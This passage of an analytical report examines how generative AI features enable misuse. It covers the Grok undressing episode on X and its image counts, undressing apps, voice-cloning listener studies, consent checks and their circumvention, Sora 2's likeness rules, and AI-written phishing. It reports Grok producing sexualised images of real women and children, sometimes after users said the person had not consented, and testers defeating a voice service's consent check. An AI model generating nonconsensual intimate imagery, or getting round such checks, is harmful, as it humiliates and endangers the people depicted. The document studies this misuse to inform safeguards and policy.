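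Concealment matters because societies prevent a good deal of harm by threatening to punish it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could weaken this deterrent by helping wrongdoers avoid surveillance. They note that AI may also help investigators, but do not say which side will gain more.

Finally, a product with *built-in distribution* can deliver harmful material as well as make it. With most image generators, users have to share the results themselves. When users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok digitally undress women in replies to the women's own posts, the product published the pictures and notified the women. The legal website Lawfare described each notification as a new instance of harassment.

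### A small numerical model

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. The expected harm from a tool over a year is

*H* = *N*(*e*) × *a* × *p* × *h*

where *N*(*e*) is the number of people willing to misuse the tool when doing so takes effort *e*, *a* is the number of attempts each of them makes, *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *h* is the harm done by each success. Replacing skill mostly raises *N*, because it lowers the effort. Volume raises *a*, and realism raises *p*. Built-in distribution can raise both *p* and *h*.

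This example compares two versions of a hypothetical tool that makes fake sexual pictures from ordinary photographs, in a city of a million people. One is a button in a popular phone app, and the other is free software that takes a weekend to install and learn. An attempt succeeds if the picture is convincing and reaches somebody who knows the victim. **All the numbers below are invented** to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

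| | One-tap button | Software to install |
|---|---|---|
| People willing to misuse it (*N*) | 2,000 | 50 |
| Attempts per person per year (*a*) | 5 | 40 |
| Share of attempts that succeed (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Harm per success, in arbitrary units (*h*) | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Total harm (*H*)** | **8,000** | **2,700** |

Each person who installs the software does 54 units of harm a year, compared with 4 for each person who uses the button. The button still leads to about three times as much harm in total because forty times as many people use it.

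This result depends on the invented numbers. If about 150 people, rather than 50, were willing to install the software, the two versions would do roughly equal harm, and with more people than that, the software would do more. Knowing that one version is easier to use is therefore not enough to tell which is worse.

Now suppose that both versions are available, and that the 50 most determined people prefer the software. They do 2,700 units of harm, and the other 1,950 people do 7,800 with the button, for a total of 10,500. If the company removes the button and the casual users give up, the total falls by about three quarters, to 2,700. So a product's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, can be large even when determined people have alternatives.

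The benefit of removing an easy option depends on how many people stop and how many go elsewhere. If 100 of the casual users installed the software and became as active as the original 50, the total would be 8,100, and most of the benefit would disappear. One harassment specialist told Kelley and colleagues that some abusers were already moving to open-source models as commercial chatbots added safeguards.

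The four factors also affect one another. Suppose the company keeps the button and adds a safety filter that blocks nine attempts in ten. With only the button available, harm would fall from 8,000 to 800 if people tried as often as before, but only to 2,400 if they tried three times as often. The filter would block the same share of attempts in both cases, so a company that reported only that share would miss the difference.

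Murray and colleagues used the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. In these models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk for seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. The team advised against using its exact figures for decisions. One reason for caution is that when nine security experts estimated the effects of AI on one kind of attack, they disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the size of the damage than about the chances of success. Companies can measure success rates by testing their own products, but it is much harder to find out how many people would attempt an attack if it were easier.

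### What people did with the early tools

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out how people misused generative AI in its first years. For the paper, researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They used a monitoring tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and also searched manually for keywords such as "deepfake" and "misuse". After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently read each report and recorded the tactics involved, then discussed any disagreements. Where they could, they also recorded who was responsible, what that person wanted and whether the material was text, images, audio or video.

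Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using what the systems could already do, such as imitating a voice or generating pictures. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, most of them demonstrations by researchers and only two of them real-world attacks. Marchal and colleagues concluded that most misuse relied on easily accessible capabilities and took little technical expertise, although they gave no separate figure for expertise.

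That conclusion supports the premise that AI makes some steps easier, but it offers less support for the premise that this ease draws in more people. Many of the tactics were older than generative AI, and one can seldom tell from a news report whether the person would have found another way. The 191 cases also don't measure how common misuse was. Journalists favour striking stories, and skilled wrongdoers are better at staying out of the news, so media reports probably exaggerate the share of misuse that is unskilled.

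The study is also dated, since it ended before AI video became widely convincing and most of its cases involved models that took only text prompts. Kamachee and colleagues quote later figures that are much larger. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, discovered about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024.

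These increases are consistent with the argument that misuse grows as tools become easier to use, but they could have other causes. Better detection and greater awareness also produce more reports, and a multiple of 265 is only possible from a small starting number. The American figures include grooming guides and undressing apps as well as images. Two years after the Google study ended, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no comprehensive analysis of how often such harms occur, partly because victims are often too embarrassed or afraid to report them.

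### Is the tool neutral?

One objection to this argument is that a tool does nothing until somebody uses it, so the user bears all the responsibility. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, an Ars Technica article on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), quotes an X user who wrote during the outcry over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 that blaming the chatbot was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". X's safety team also focused on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to TechRadar, Elon Musk, who owns X, stressed that Grok generates images only when users request them.

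Musk's observation is true, and people who request such pictures are to blame. The argument about affordances is compatible with blaming them, because it concerns how many people make harmful requests and how many of those requests succeed. A chemist who sells poison without asking questions may share responsibility for a murder without making the poisoner less guilty.

The pen is also a poor comparison. A pen supplies almost none of the skill, so buying one doesn't enable someone to draw a convincing portrait if they couldn't already. A pen's manufacturer can't stop anyone from writing a threat with it, whereas a company that runs an image generator can check every request. The American Spectator's *Blame Everyone for Grok's Perverted Porn Problem* makes a similar point about hammers, noting that Google and OpenAI had built safeguards that no toolmaker could. The comparison works better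 for an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, because its developer can no longer check requests. The developer could still have made different choices before releasing the model.

People who want to punish users also assume that users respond to deterrents. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* reports that xAI, Musk's AI company, sued a user over illegal images. The suit could deter others only if some of them would stop when the risk went up. If the threat of legal action can reduce the number of people who misuse a tool, a more difficult interface may too.

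A more modest form of the objection, that the same tools serve good and bad purposes, is harder to answer. A child-safety specialist in the workshops run by Kelley and colleagues made this point, noting that opponents of extremism can use the tools to answer propaganda. The formula above counts only harm, so a tool with a large total may still do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on its legitimate uses and on how much restrictions would burden the people who rely on them, a balance known as the misuse-use tradeoff.

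### Does a wider range of uses mean more risk?

A product with few uses can be more dangerous than one with many. Undressing apps, for example, do one thing, and it is harmful nearly every time someone does it to another person's photograph without permission. They are also popular. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 providers of fake intimate images whose websites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

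A general photo editor may have hundreds of uses, nearly all of them harmless, and still do as much damage as an undressing app because far more people have it. In an invented example, an undressing app with 10,000 users, 90 per cent of whom misuse it, has 9,000 abusers. An editor with 100 million users, one in 10,000 of whom misuses it, has 10,000. The public would lose almost nothing if the undressing app were banned, but nearly 100 million people would lose a useful tool if the editor were.

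A wide range of uses tends to produce a wide range of harms. Marchal and colleagues found that people used impersonation, the most common tactic in their data, for different ends. They linked it to fraud 22 times, to manipulating public opinion 20 times, to parody four times and to harassment three times. A company that tested its voice generator only for fraud might therefore miss its use in election propaganda.

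### Harmless features in combination

Image-editing features, like a voice model connected to a phone line, can be more dangerous together than apart. DreamBooth lets people put a family member into an invented scene, and *inpainting*, which redraws a chosen part of a picture, lets them remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. Both have plenty of innocent uses, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, techniques like these, combined with simpler interfaces and models that hobbyists had trained further on pornography, let people without technical skill produce sexual images of private individuals. Marchal and colleagues also found that people running influence campaigns often used AI both to invent online personas and to mass-produce their posts, creating networks of fake accounts that seemed to belong to real people.

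Success rates show why combinations of features matter so much. Suppose that a fake picture fools people only if it has both a recognisable face and a believable scene, and that an unskilled user has a one in ten chance of getting each right. If the two chances are independent, the user succeeds one time in a hundred. A feature that raises either chance to nine in ten raises the success rate to 9 per cent, a gain of eight percentage points. With both features, the rate is 81 per cent, a gain of eighty points. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern holds whenever an act needs several steps to succeed.

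## Harassment: sexual images of real people

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs those people had posted. In less than two weeks, the Grok account published roughly two or three million sexualised pictures, most of them of women.

Undressing apps have existed since at least 2017, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older four-step process, in which a user had to find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it. On X, the tool and the photograph were already in the same place, and asking for the picture also published it.

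### Two weeks around New Year

Grok had been part of X since December 2024. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that during December 2025, more and more people tagged the chatbot under other users' photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini".

X also put an "Edit image" button on photographs. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), hovering over a picture brought up an icon, and clicking it opened a box where the user could type any change. X didn't ask the photograph's owner for permission or tell them about the edit, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that owners had no way to opt out.

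Sources differ by five days on when X released the button, which matters for explaining what happened next. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, and The Independent both give 29 December. But Creative Bloq reproduces users' complaints about the button from 24 December, and Elon Musk, X's owner, advertised it on 25 December with a video of someone adding two children to a photograph of a couple. X may have released it in stages.

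On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. Requests then rose sharply, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On 9 January 2026 (8 January in the New York Times account), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) noted that these measures applied to subscribers too. X blocked such edits worldwide but, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. Neither restriction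 covered Grok's own website and app. By then several governments had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

### What the design invited

In Davis's terms, the edit button *encouraged* people to alter strangers' photographs, because it appeared on the photographs themselves. It only *allowed* them to make images that undressed the people in them, since the text box accepted a request for a bikini as readily as one for a new background.

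Tagging Grok in a reply, by contrast, made the picture public. It appeared in the thread, so someone who might have kept a fake picture private had to show it to everybody reading, often including the woman in it. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European research organisation, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of the replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, including questions of fact, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for pictures.

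80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) concedes that anyone could already download a picture and put it through an image generator. X's AI edit button reduced this to a click and gave neither the picture's owner nor the person in it a way to prevent it.

Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, introduced a separate "spicy" mode on Grok's own site in August 2025. Adarsh (2025) reported in *Grok's 'Spicy' Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* that paying users could make sexually explicit videos with it. A labelled option like this *encourages* sexual material in general, because it shows customers that the product is meant for it. Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans", and the company's rules forbade explicit pictures of real people without their consent, but a label can't enforce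 that distinction. It is doubtful that the mode did much to cause the surge on X, since the Grok account there typically refused full nudity and most users were asking for bikinis or underwear. It may have made those requests seem more legitimate by suggesting that the company didn't mind.

### Counting the pictures

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled pictures were sexualised, and that 101 of those probably showed children. An AI model helped to sort the pictures, which made a sample of this size practical, but the counts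 therefore depend on how often its classifications would match a person's.

The extrapolation is simple to repeat:

- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975 per cent, and 64.975 per cent of 4.6 million is about 2.99 million
- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505 per cent, and 0.505 per cent of 4.6 million is about 23,200

CCDH published slightly higher figures, 3,002,712 and 23,338, because the unrounded total was closer to 4.62 million. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X.

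Random sampling adds little error to the main estimate. The standard error of the share is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin is roughly 30,000 pictures either way. Classification errors could matter far more. If CCDH had wrongly counted one in ten of its sexualised pictures, and had missed none, the total would fall by 300,000.

The figure for children is less certain. It is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and age is hard to judge from a generated face. Bouchaud manually examined the pictures in the AI Forensics sample that seemed to show people aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls and young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15 per cent of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's share, although the two studies' dates and definitions differ.

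CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. It therefore counted a picture of a woman in a bikini the same way whether Grok had undressed her or had only edited the sunset in a beach photograph she had posted herself. Some of the people pictured may not have been real. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis noted that CCDH did not say how many of the pictures lacked consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* later described the estimate as three million "explicit images", a much narrower category than CCDH's, which included swimwear.

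Other counts from those weeks used different methods. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini model label 20,000 pictures and checked 100 by hand, enough to catch a large error but with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 pictures from the first week of January and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and reviewed a selection themselves. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

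| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 pictures |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% of 20,000, or about 3.0 million in all |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in all |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed pictures | About 6,700 an hour |

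These results are closer than they look. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 pictures a day, Conger and colleagues' to 200,000, and CCDH's to about 270,000. CCDH's is higher mostly because it includes men. For women alone, Newswav gives CCDH's estimate as almost two million over eleven days, compared with the New York Times figure of 1.8 million over nine. All of them relied on software to judge the pictures, so they could share some errors, but it isn't plausible that the errors are so large that the true total is in the thousands rather than the millions.

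### What set off the surge

Conger and colleagues also found that in the nine days up to 30 December, before the surge, the Grok account posted 311,762 pictures, or about 35,000 a day. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, or about 490,000 a day, fourteen times as many.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the 311,762 earlier pictures were sexualised. But even if all of them had been sexualised pictures of women, the 1.8 million that followed would be nearly six times as many. The real increase must have been larger, since some of the earlier pictures were surely harmless.

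The button can't have caused all of this by itself, because the dates don't fit well. If users were already complaining about it on 24 December, at least some of them had it for most of the quiet period. Its effect may have been delayed, since a new feature takes time to spread and many people were on holiday. But people had also been tagging Grok to request these pictures all month, and the counts don't separate those pictures from ones made with the button.

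Musk's pictures on 31 December fit the timing better. In Davis and Chouinard's framework, the button mainly reduced the *dexterity* that the edit required, while the pictures affected the other two conditions, *perception* and *legitimacy*. Far more people now knew what Grok would do, and a joke by its owner made the practice seem more acceptable, although putting yourself in a bikini is very different from doing it to a stranger. News coverage presumably spread the knowledge further, even when the journalists were appalled.

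Users kept the surge going by copying one another's requests. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) collected 1,625 requests for abusive pictures from one hour on 7 January, 72 per cent of them about women. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that more than half used similar or repeated wording, with dozens of nearly identical prompts. CIR collected the requests by keyword, which makes repetition look more common than it was. But copying was easy on X because each successful request appeared publicly above its result, so anyone who saw one could reuse wording that had worked.

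All of this depended on weak filters. AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts worked on Grok without any tricks. Refusal was technically possible. According to Digital Camera World, Grok began to answer similar requests with "I can't help with that" after an earlier report about undressed photographs. CIR notes that far less abuse was visible from ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards. This suggests that safeguards helped, but the comparison is partly unfair to Grok because neither rival posted its pictures under strangers' photographs, where researchers could count them.

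The case is therefore strong evidence about the combined effect of several features, but not about how much each contributed. When a free tool with weak filters was placed next to the photographs, published its results and had a famous promoter, abuse grew within days to nearly six times its earlier level, and probably to much more than that. This didn't require the model to have a new ability. X could probably measure each feature's contribution, for instance by comparing users who received the button on different days, but in late 2025 it turned down a request from Fontana and colleagues for data on Grok.

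Two further doubts limit what other companies can infer. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argues that the episode followed years of rampant abuse on the platform. The same button might have done much less damage on a site with different users and stricter moderators. Some of the people who used Grok might also have used an undressing app otherwise, in which case Grok added less harm than the raw count implies. They seem unlikely to account for most of the use, given how many users joined in only after a public joke, but nobody has measured their share.

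### After the restrictions

AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 per cent of Grok's pictures on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody had subscribed in response and existing subscribers had carried on as before, the paywall would have removed 78 per cent of the volume. Conger and colleagues report a significant drop but give no figure. Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026 alongside Oregon's, argued in the complaint that the change "simply made that generation profitable" (quoted in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). CIR saw one advantage in charging, because people who have given billing details are easier to trace and ban.

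The kind of picture changed as well. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of its sample from around New Year, but in fewer than 10 per cent of pictures by 13 and 14 January. X announced its technical block only on the 14th, so most of the fall probably happened before the block and resulted from the paywall, unannounced filters or users losing interest.

After the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so users willing to settle for those images were only mildly discouraged. Reuters tested the system again later in January, with nine reporters trying dozens of prompts, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026) reports that Grok still produced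 sexualised pictures in private use, even when the reporters warned that the person had not consented.

Fontana and colleagues made the most careful count from after the block. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made a picture. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexual picture of a real person and got one. A human reviewer checked every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94 per cent without the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the photograph.

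That 3 per cent is not comparable with CCDH's 65 per cent, because CCDH counted any picture that looked sexualised, while the Delft team required an explicit request and a picture of a real person. The Delft team's human reviewer also rejected 42 per cent of what the model had flagged, and a similar check would lower most purely automatic counts. The fall that AI Forensics found, from half to under a tenth, is the better guide to the change because AI Forensics used the same measure both times.

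Most of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were for edits to an existing photograph. About 60 per cent asked for more revealing clothes, 42 per cent for the removal of clothing or more nudity, and 15 per cent for a change of material, for example to something transparent. Many conversations combined several such changes, each of which may look innocent on its own. Of 839 users, the 170 who returned with further requests accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. The restrictions may have caused this concentration by driving off casual users, but without a comparable figure from early January, it could equally be typical of such abuse.

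NewsX reported that in April an NBC News review found dozens of sexualised deepfakes that users had posted on X over the previous month. X said it prohibited people from using its tools to undress real people.

Journalists at WIRED looked again in June, checking hundreds of public links to Grok.com. They found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress, according to IBTimes UK. Some were photorealistic, and users had shared a few on X only days before. Many users described what they wanted indirectly, without explicit words. When WIRED tried problematic prompts on rival products, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini rejected one and carried out another. The material disappeared from Grok.com after WIRED asked about it.

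In the same article, researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, a rough sign that the filters were hindering them. That month, however, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked.

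### Undressing apps

The makers of undressing apps are open about what their products are for. Fontana and colleagues summarise two studies from 2025. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 popular websites and found that many were designed to undress women in images and also offered to place them in sexual positions. Williams analysed 29 apps and concluded that their design, marketing and ways of making money encouraged people to create these images.

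Advertisements for these apps give people the idea of making such images, as Musk's joke did for Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, points out that the problem on X went well beyond Grok. Marsh quotes an advertisement posted there that asks whether readers have ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". It suggests targeting people the customer knows rather than film stars.

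Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography until it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak. Grok posted more sexualised pictures than that in an average day of its surge. These totals are a poor comparison of harm, because a pornographic video and a still picture of someone in a bikini are not equally harmful. Grok's pictures were usually milder, but they were much more likely to reach friends of the person shown.

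### The people in the pictures

Celebrities were a minority of the targets. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of the pictures in Bouchaud's sample. Fontana and colleagues classed 23 per cent of the targets in their later sample as private individuals, but that figure is rough because the model assigned the right public role only 52 per cent of the time. About 81 per cent of the targets appeared to be women.

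Bouchaud describes teenagers, most of them girls, who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as showing them as ballerinas. Other users then replied asking for sexualised versions, and Grok supplied them. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who wrote on 5 January, "Immediately delete this," and added that she had not given permission. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI that month over explicit deepfakes of her.

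Research suggests that sexual image abuse can have serious effects on victims. In a 2021 study cited by Fontana and colleagues, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people and found harm that went beyond immediate distress to broken relationships, isolation and a sense of threat to the person's whole existence. The study covers image-based sexual abuse in general and predates Grok's editing tools, so it can't show how often a fake bikini picture has such effects. Fontana and colleagues did not study what happened to the people in their sample.

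The design also helped victims less than it helped their abusers. In an audit of X published in 2024, Qiwei and colleagues reported sexual pictures either as non-consensual nudity or as copyright infringement. Over three weeks, X removed none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed pictures reported for copyright infringement.

The damage extends to people nobody has targeted yet. Under altered wedding photographs and professional portraits, CIR's analysts saw users asking why the woman had posted a picture of herself. On 24 December, a week before the surge, one user urged others on X not to post any real photographs, for their own safety. Users had no setting to switch the editing off, so withholding photographs was the only reliable protection, and it meant giving up an ordinary use of a social network.

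## Impersonation and deception: voices, faces and messages

Fraud works only if somebody believes something false, whereas a fake picture can humiliate the woman in it even when everybody who sees it knows it is fake. *Deception* means causing a false belief of any sort. *Impersonation* means deceiving people by passing as a particular person, such as the victim's son or the head of the victim's company. Someone who writes love letters as an invented engineer is deceiving people but not impersonating anyone.

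An impersonator usually needs a *likeness from a small sample*, a copy of somebody's voice or face made from whatever recordings are available. Other affordances help with all kinds of deception. *Live conversation* lets a deceiver answer a doubtful victim's questions. *Fluent text in any language* removes the clumsy phrasing that used to reveal many frauds, and *automated sending* lets one person contact thousands of people.

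A deception may need only some of these. In January 2024, the political consultant Steven Kramer had a recorded message sent to probably tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters. In it, a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that sold instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The scheme needed a likeness and automated dialling, but not live conversation, because people don't expect to converse with a recorded message.

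### How software copies a voice

A cloning model such as OpenAI's Voice Engine needs only a short sample of a person's voice because it can already turn text into speech. The sample has to supply only what sets the speaker's voice apart, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. In a common design, one part of the software reduces the sample to a *speaker embedding*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and another part generates speech from the embedding and a text.

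Embeddings also let software measure how alike two voices are. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two recordings, their cosine similarity is

*c* = **a** · **b** ÷ (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Some banks identify customers on the phone in roughly this way, accepting a caller whose voice is similar enough to a stored recording. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, warn that a typical system would probably accept a clone as the customer, even a clone that human listeners would take for somebody else. A fraudster may have more luck with the bank's software than with the customer's mother.

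### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant service, using only two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips, typically a few seconds long, to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not tell the listeners that some clips were AI-generated. The median listener answered "same person" for 83 per cent of the pairs that put a real voice beside its clone. The figure was 100 per cent for two real recordings of one speaker and 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices.

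Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, where guessing would score 50, so about 39 per cent of the clones passed as human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of 80 per cent for AI voices mistaken for real speakers, which is much closer to the result on identity than to this one. Listeners who think that two clips sound like the same man haven't necessarily decided that both are genuine.

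Tang and Groh ran a much larger test in 2026, with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and a newer commercial cloning system. Clones did worse in this test, with listeners judging a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59 per cent of responses. But listeners matched two real recordings of one speaker in only 69 per cent of responses, perhaps because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. They also judged two different people of similar accent, age and gender to be the same person in 26 per cent of responses.

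The raw percentages therefore make the two experiments look further apart than they are. In Tang and Groh's data, a clone covered 33 of the 43 percentage points between a stranger's voice and the speaker's own, or 77 per cent. The same calculation for Barrington and colleagues gives 81 per cent. The comparison is rough because one figure uses pooled responses and the other the median listener, but in both experiments a clone had about four fifths of the effect of the real voice.

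Clones did better still in a British experiment on whether voices sound human. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human. In a second group of 50, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which may have made the real voices sound less human than usual.

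It is hard to say how far these findings apply to telephone fraud. In nearly four fifths of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't name the speaker. A mother knows her son's voice, and earlier research has found that familiarity helps people match voices, so she may be harder to fool. But if she gets a call at midnight saying he has been in a car crash, she is less likely to judge the voice calmly. She also hears it over a phone line, from someone who knows her son's name. None of these experiments included a live conversation, so they measured how alike the voices sounded, not whether the whole deception would work.

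### What counts as consent to a copy

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, compared six products and concluded that four of them lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Consumer Reports is an American non-profit that tests products for shoppers. NBC Miami described what each product asked for:

| Product | Proof of consent | What the proof was worth |
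|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box stating that the speaker had agreed | The user's word |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time instead of an uploaded file | Testers got round it by playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

In Davis's terms, the four products with a tick-box *demanded* a tick but only *requested* consent. Someone with a stranger's TikTok video could tick the box as easily as someone with permission. The box might still deter a person who hadn't realised that consent mattered, and anyone who ticks it will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

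Resemble AI's check failed because a live recording shows only that sound reached a microphone at that moment, and the sound can come from a loudspeaker. Descript's check is better because it requires a statement that few people have ever been recorded reading aloud. OpenAI had adopted a similar check for its own custom voices by October 2026. However, a clone made with a product that requires only a ticked box could read Descript's statement, so the strength of each company's check depends on what its competitors allow.

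Requiring a spoken statement can also exclude people with the best reasons for wanting a clone. The Rhode Island patient whose doctors restored her voice, for example, might have struggled to read a set sentence aloud. A company that wants to serve such patients needs another way to establish consent, probably a slower one that involves a person.

### Faces: Sora 2

OpenAI tried to build consent into the product when it released Sora 2, a video generator with sound, and its app on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos uploaded a short clip of themselves moving and talking, which served as a template called a *cameo*. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched Sora 2*, people had to opt in and verify their identity, and friends could use a cameo only with permission. The person shown could see every video that featured them and limit or withdraw access at any time.

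These rules would have achieved little if users could have uploaded photographs of other people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card* describes restrictions on uploading any image with a photorealistic person in it, and on uploading videos at all. OpenAI also began with a limited number of invitations and set stricter thresholds for material involving minors. Three months later on X, a stranger needed only a woman's holiday photograph to have Grok produce an image of her undressed, a use of photographs that Sora's upload rules were meant to prevent.

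Many of the videos people made with cameos were comic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let everyone use his likeness, and users made videos of him shoplifting. Sora also let users depict historical figures, who could neither enrol nor object, and this caused more serious problems. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request after some users made disrespectful ones.

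Consenting to the use of one's likeness also doesn't mean consenting to every use of it. A friend with permission could have made a clip of someone confessing to a theft. The person shown could find the clip in the app, but had no such control over a copy that somebody had saved and posted elsewhere. Someone who wanted to deceive strangers might not need a real person's likeness, since they could use an invented witness to an invented explosion.

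OpenAI later loosened its rules. In *Creating with Sora safely*, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) dates to 23 March 2026, the company said that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them consented. For these photographs, OpenAI had replaced an identity check with the user's word, which Consumer Reports had found inadequate in voice products. OpenAI offset the change by setting tighter limits on videos made from such photographs than on cameos (by then renamed Characters), adding further limits for pictures of children, and watermarking every video.

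It is now difficult to find out whether those limits were enough. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, less than five weeks after the March announcement, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

### Messages that people click on

*Phishing* messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to its recipient. Researchers can measure both fairly well by sending harmless imitations and counting the clicks.

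| Experiment | Recipients | Clicked on AI-written email | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 people, mostly from universities | 54% (personalised) | 54% for human experts' email, 12% for ordinary phishing |
| Reuters, 2025 | 108 older Americans | About 11% | None |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 staff of a German university | 10.0% (personalised), 3.7% (generic) | 24.2% for emails personalised by hand, 4.1% for a generic human one |

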